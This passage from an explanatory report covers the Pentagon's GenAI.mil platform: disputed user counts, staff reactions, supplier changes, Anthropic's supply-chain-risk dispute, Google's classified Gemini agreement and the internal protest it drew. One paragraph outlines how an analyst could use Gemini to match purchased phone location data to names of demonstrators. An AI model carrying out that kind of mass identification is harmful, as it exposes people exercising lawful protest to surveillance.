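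| 23 June | Over 1.6 million | People who had ever used it | CDAO |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | Users | Kelley |
| 31 August | Over 1.7 million | Unique users since launch | Department of War |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | People who had ever used it | Harper |
| 22 September | About 500,000 | People using it nearly every day | Harper |
| Late September | Over 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

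James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said the 80,000 were people using "homebrew" models that the Air Force Research Laboratory and others had built, though they are often described as GenAI.mil's users at launch. Mazol dated the figure to the start of Trump's second term, while Michael dated it to December 2025. Either way, the increase from 80,000 to 1.5 million doesn't measure GenAI.mil's own growth, because the 80,000 were using the older tools.

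The 1.5 million figure for June was almost certainly the total number of people who had ever used GenAI.mil. Michael said that "one-and-a-half-million people" out of three and a half million were "using AI every day", so Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported 1.5 million daily users. But eleven days later, the CDAO's count of everyone who had ever used the platform was only slightly higher. If Michael had meant daily users, nearly everyone who had ever tried GenAI.mil would have been using it every day, which is very unlikely given Mazol's estimate of half a million near-daily users in September.

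The September figures are harder to reconcile, because a platform can't have two million users in a week if only 1.7 million people have ever used it. Mazol may have been repeating an old total, since officials had been giving roughly the same number since July. Or the weekly count might include some people more than once, for example if they used several products. Until the Pentagon explains how it counts users, 1.7 million people in total and half a million regular users are the safer figures.

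The share of staff who use GenAI.mil is uncertain. Marcuse equates 1.7 million users with "more than 42 percent" of the defence population, which implies about four million people. Of the Pentagon's usual figure of three million, 1.7 million would be more than half. Some of those who don't use GenAI.mil have little reason to, since, as Glassman pointed out, the department employs many mechanics and others who do not work at a computer.

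### Accuracy, time saved and users' reactions

Early opinions were mixed. A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that Gemini was "one of the better, if not the best" of the models the military had supplied. Another defence official said people were "furious" that the platform offered less than NIPRGPT, an older in-house chatbot that the military was retiring. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use GenAI.mil until someone specified which tasks it was for. A reservist who used it for 60-day training plans found them acceptable, though they lacked the military's standard terms and contained some "AI slop".

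Users often complained about training. The Pentagon had promised free courses at launch, but more than a week later users still said they had little guidance. By June, according to Michael, 50,000 people had signed up for training and there was a waiting list. That is a small number compared with 1.5 million users, and training matters because the main safeguard against errors is a person who knows how to check the answers.

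The evidence on time saved consists of officials' examples. Michael described an annual report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time and that the software could help finish in five. Glassman gave a similar example of a short-handed team that thought its report was its best in five years. Neither official identified the report, and Michael did not make clear whether the five hours include checking. Glassman also said there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, which he compared to the switch from typewriters to word processors. It should still be possible to time a sample of reports and count their errors, but the Pentagon has not published such a test.

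*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a less flattering comparison from an official who spoke anonymously in September. The official said that 20 minutes at home with a paid subscription to Claude, Anthropic's model, could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not connect to the official's inbox or to other software, and the official said, "I can't build agents." That seems to contradict the Pentagon's count of agents, but the official most likely meant agents that carry out work across several programs, whereas many of those on GenAI.mil may be chatbots with saved instructions.

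Google has shortened the Pentagon's wait for new models. It released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the Pentagon and the public on the same day, 19 May 2026, which Marcuse called unprecedented. But Pentagon staff could still get less done with the model than other users, because they could not connect it to their other tools.

### ChatGPT and Grok join Gemini

Gemini was the only commercial model family on GenAI.mil for almost nine months, longer than the Pentagon had planned. At launch, the site's menu listed ChatGPT, Grok and Claude as coming soon. The Pentagon signed an agreement with xAI for Grok in December 2025 and announced its OpenAI partnership in February 2026. It dropped Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over conditions of use. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, with Grok renamed Starshield AI. Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that staff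 can now get "a first, second and third opinion". Both new models have IL5 authorisation, as Gemini does.

The Pentagon wanted several suppliers to avoid depending on one. In September Michael said it had been a mistake for the department to be "solely reliant on one model", referring to Anthropic's. He asked what would have happened if that model had been Gemini, or another, and had fallen behind its rivals. His argument also applied to GenAI.mil, where staff had had only Gemini until ten days earlier. Later that month Mazol said the Pentagon would also put frontier models on its Secret and Top Secret networks.

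Having three models makes it easier to replace a supplier, but staff may still become tied to one. Many have already built agents with Google's tools, while ChatGPT has custom assistants and Grok has reusable "playbooks". If staff can't move this work between products, they will have to rebuild it when they change supplier. A defence official warned of this in the platform's first week, describing GenAI.mil as a set of separate commercial products "that you lock yourself into".

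## The 2026 agreement on classified use and the opposition inside Google

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic's contract prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", and on 26 February the company refused to drop either prohibition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously given only to foreign companies. He made the label formal on 3 March.

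Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results so far. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel supply chain risk label by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case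 Next?*, predicted that the judges would probably grant it.

### What Google agreed to

Google signed its own agreement while both cases were under way. The Pentagon's Emil Michael had said in March that Google's AI agents would start on unclassified networks "and then we'll get to classified and top secret", as Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reported. The two sides signed at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to a person cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google confirmed the next day that it had amended its existing Pentagon contract. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) identifies that contract as the $200 million award and says it also covered GenAI.mil.

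Neither side has published the agreement, and its full details are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Most of the known wording comes from The Information, a technology news site that relied on an anonymous source. Reuters said in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify the wording when the story broke.

The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Other outlets have since supported this part of the account. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) cites an official in Michael's office who confirmed the "lawful use" language, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites a source familiar with the agreement who also confirmed it. Google had reportedly already accepted much the same terms for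 unclassified work. In February, Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who later resigned, pointed colleagues to press reports that Google had agreed to "all lawful purposes" for that work and removed some of the model's restrictions.

The agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. It also requires Google to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", a term quoted in Schoon's *Google’s updated Pentagon deal uses Gemini for ‘any lawful government purpose’*. Some adjustments would be uncontroversial, such as letting Gemini discuss explosives with a bomb-disposal team, but the same term would apply if Gemini refused to help choose targets.

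The agreement mentions the two subjects over which Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon. According to PYMNTS, both sides accept that Gemini is "not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons, a term that here also covers choosing targets. The sentence ends with a condition, "without appropriate human oversight and control". The Information reported that Google proposed language of this kind during the negotiations. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* described the agreement as having no such carve-outs, which is wrong if the quotation is genuine, though the carve-outs may have little force. It is also unclear whether the condition about human oversight applies only to weapons or to surveillance too, in which case the Pentagon could conduct mass surveillance as long as people supervised it.

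### Why the limits may not bind the Pentagon

Experts cited by Nolan said the wording on surveillance and weapons creates no enforceable obligation. A contract usually creates a duty with words such as "shall not", whereas "not intended for" describes the parties' intentions and "should not" reads more like advice. Even if a court treated the sentence as a promise, the Pentagon could argue that its own procedures provided "appropriate" oversight.

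The law doesn't define what is appropriate either. No US law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can rewrite it. Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule", because a person with less than five seconds to decide may simply approve whatever the machine proposes. Congress had made little progress on such rules by the time Google signed.

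An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that today's language models are too large and slow to run on a drone. So in the near term, Gemini is more likely to help people analyse possible targets than to fly a weapon. The researcher worried most about the precedent, because companies would find it hard to tighten these terms once their models could do more.

Surveillance is a more immediate problem. Suppose a Pentagon analyst wants to know who attended a demonstration. Brokers sell location records collected by phone apps, and each record typically gives a device's identifier, a time and a position. The analyst could ask Gemini to write a program that finds every device at the demonstration, works out where each one is overnight, and matches those addresses to names in another purchased file. The program could do for everyone in the crowd what an investigator could do by hand for one person.

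Although several US laws seem to prohibit mass surveillance of citizens, legal experts told Nolan that the government may buy commercial data and feed it to AI systems. The analyst's search could therefore count as a lawful purpose. Google could object that Gemini "should not be used for" it, but the Pentagon could reply that a trained analyst had supervised the work. Google would have no veto. If Gemini refused the request, the Pentagon could ask Google to change the filter. On an air-gapped network, Google would probably never learn of the search. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used Gemini in this way.

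OpenAI seems to have kept more control than Google. It says it retains "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain "some kind of contractual guarantee" against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. He found no such guarantee in Google's contract. If OpenAI's guarantee covers purchased location data, OpenAI could at least complain of a breach.

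| Subject | Anthropic's earlier contract | OpenAI, from its published terms | Google, from reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic mass surveillance | Prohibited | Some kinds apparently prohibited | "Should not be used for" it |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited for lethal warfare | OpenAI says it has a red line | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate oversight |
| Safety filters | Claude kept built-in restrictions | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google must help to adjust them |

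On the available evidence, Google's agreement was "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's, according to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence. That evidence is limited because OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and Bullock warned that other parts might undermine its assurances.

### How Google and the Pentagon defend it

Google presented the agreement as ordinary government business. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company helps agencies with logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. Google called its approach responsible because it was offering "API access to our commercial models" on standard industry terms. API access lets a customer's software send requests to Gemini. The spokesperson also said that Google remained committed to a "private and public sector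 consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

The examples are real uses, but the reported terms don't limit the Pentagon to them. API access is also less reassuring than it seems, because requests on an air-gapped network never leave the customer's machines, so Google can't check them for misuse.

The day after the signing, Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, wrote in a memo to staff, "We have proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days" (Financial Times, *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*). He argued that staying engaged with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. According to Miller (2026), in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*, he did not directly confirm that the contract existed or explain how anyone would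 check compliance on a classified system.

Pentagon officials say they don't want to conduct mass domestic surveillance or use fully autonomous weapons. They object to letting a private company have the final say over how the military uses a product, the Washington Examiner reported. That is a serious argument, since voters can remove a government but not Google's board. It would be stronger if Congress had set rules for these uses, because without them the Pentagon decides much of what counts as "lawful". It is also unclear why the Pentagon would refuse to sign a binding ban on things it says it doesn't want to do, unless it expects disputes over what counts as surveillance or an autonomous weapon.

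Cameron Stanley also defended the agreement as a way to avoid depending on a single supplier. "Overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing," he told CNBC, according to Claw Times.

### The May announcement and Senator Warren's letter

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks: Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that had not yet publicly released a model. The Pentagon said the systems would be for "lawful operational use" at IL6 and IL7 and would "augment warfighter decision-making", but released no contract terms.

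Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth on 6 July to request the full contract language for all eight companies and ask whether their terms were identical. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies language it had refused to Anthropic. Citing reports that officials hoped the new agreements would make Anthropic give way, she suggested that the Pentagon was using its other suppliers as leverage.

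Warren's other questions concerned gaps in Google's reported terms. She asked whether the Pentagon used AI at any stage of target selection and, if so, how it checked the results. She also asked whether the Pentagon bought bulk location data and used AI to analyse it, and whether it planned to change its directive on autonomous weapons. She requested answers by 20 July, unclassified where possible. Full answers would let outsiders test Google's account without relying on anonymous sources, although even the contract text would not reveal how the military was using Gemini.

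### The opposition inside Google

Employees began organising two months before the signing. In late February Turner and some colleagues gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, urging him to oppose a deal. Dean and other Google researchers signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported in March that the brief had added to some officials' worries about relying on Google, which they already distrusted for leaving Maven. The protest may therefore have done more to make the Pentagon hesitate than to change Google's position.

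Turner also drafted a 25-page counter-proposal. It would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing systems such as missile defence. A review body under the chief scientist would have advised on contracts, and Google would have had to tell its AI staff each year about any cases in which it had overruled that body. Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Junior colleagues looked at it, but the senior staff never replied. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused such terms but argues that Google could then have declined the deal.

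The largest protest came on 27 April, the day Google signed the agreement, when employees published an open letter asking Sundar Pichai to reject all classified work. Counts that day ranged from 560 to more than 600 signatories, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Around a thousand people had signed by early May.

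The signatories objected to all classified work because Google could not monitor it. They argued that "trust us" would be the only safeguard on isolated networks, as The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* put it. Quartz (2026) reported that they also asked Google to disclose its Pentagon contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees. Their main demand would have ruled out harmless secret work, such as translating intercepted documents, as well as the uses they feared. Turner thought the demand set the limit in the wrong place, but he signed because he preferred it to having no limit.

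Google did not announce the agreement internally, and Turner learned of it at 11:45 p.m. from a Signal group chat. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, said he was "incredibly ashamed", IBTimes UK reported. Turner left on 9 June. Dean left Google later that summer, but no public evidence connects his departure with the agreement.

René Mayrhofer, a director in Android security, also resigned in June. The headline of Collins (2026), *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, comes from his explanation for resigning. He describes himself as a pacifist and privacy advocate, according to TechSpot's *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense partnerships*.

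Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind in October over more than the classified agreement. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids, and began to doubt the company when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. After news of the classified agreement, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. In a farewell letter quoted by Biddle, she urged colleagues to "stay human" and argued that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions would do net harm, an objection that limits on weapons and surveillance would not have addressed. The BBC spoke to several other DeepMind workers who had recently resigned or were preparing to leave, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

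Some of DeepMind's London staff began trying to unionise with the Communication Workers Union in 2025, partly because of the company's defence work. A union would give them a lasting organisation and some protection, which a petition does not. But a union that wins compulsory recognition in Britain can bargain over pay, hours and holidays, not over an employer's choice of customers.

### Why the protest failed this time

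More than 4,600 employees signed the Maven letter in 2018. Roughly a thousand signed the 2026 letter, although the workforce had more than doubled. The Maven protesters also had months to influence a decision about renewal, whereas employees published the 2026 letter on the day Google signed the agreement.

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told the journalist Beatrice Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers' bargaining position, and that companies now hoped AI might replace some engineers. Her explanation fits ordinary staff better than leading AI researchers, whom rivals still compete to hire. Turner doubted that Google would care if 100 engineers quit, and so had concentrated on Dean. No one of comparable standing publicly threatened to resign over the agreement.

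Google had also made organising harder. Laura Nolan said it shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. News of Maven had spread on an internal mailing list, but in 2026 the anonymous DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the agreement or the letter.

In April 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins at its offices against Project Nimbus. The firings probably discouraged occupations and walkouts more than they discouraged signing letters, since hundreds of people still signed the 2026 letter. The number of others who stayed silent out of fear is unknown.

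OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google's leaders had a ready answer to the protesters, and the Pentagon could manage without Gemini. But competition can't fully explain why Google signed the agreement after leaving Project Maven, because the Pentagon had other companies to turn to in 2018 as well.

Government pressure is a clearer difference between 2018 and 2026. In 2018 Pentagon leaders criticised Google for leaving Maven, but the company could still compete for other military work. By April 2026 it had seen the government blacklist Anthropic for refusing the same demand. Turner had warned managers that Hegseth's January order gave every AI contractor until 8 July to accept "any lawful use", and that Google's government contracts and antitrust cases left it exposed. Google has never said that it signed under pressure, and Walker's memo suggests that its leaders wanted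 the work anyway. They had dropped the weapons pledge a year before the Anthropic dispute. In 2018 protesters had faced executives who were already uneasy about Maven. Miller reported that Scott Kupor, a Trump administration official, noticed the change and called Walker's memo a "very different response".

Protest did have some effect at OpenAI. When it signed a Pentagon deal, employees objected, at least one senior employee resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it, according to Nolan. Google's employees did not have the support of a customer boycott, and their company's agreement had drawn much less public attention.
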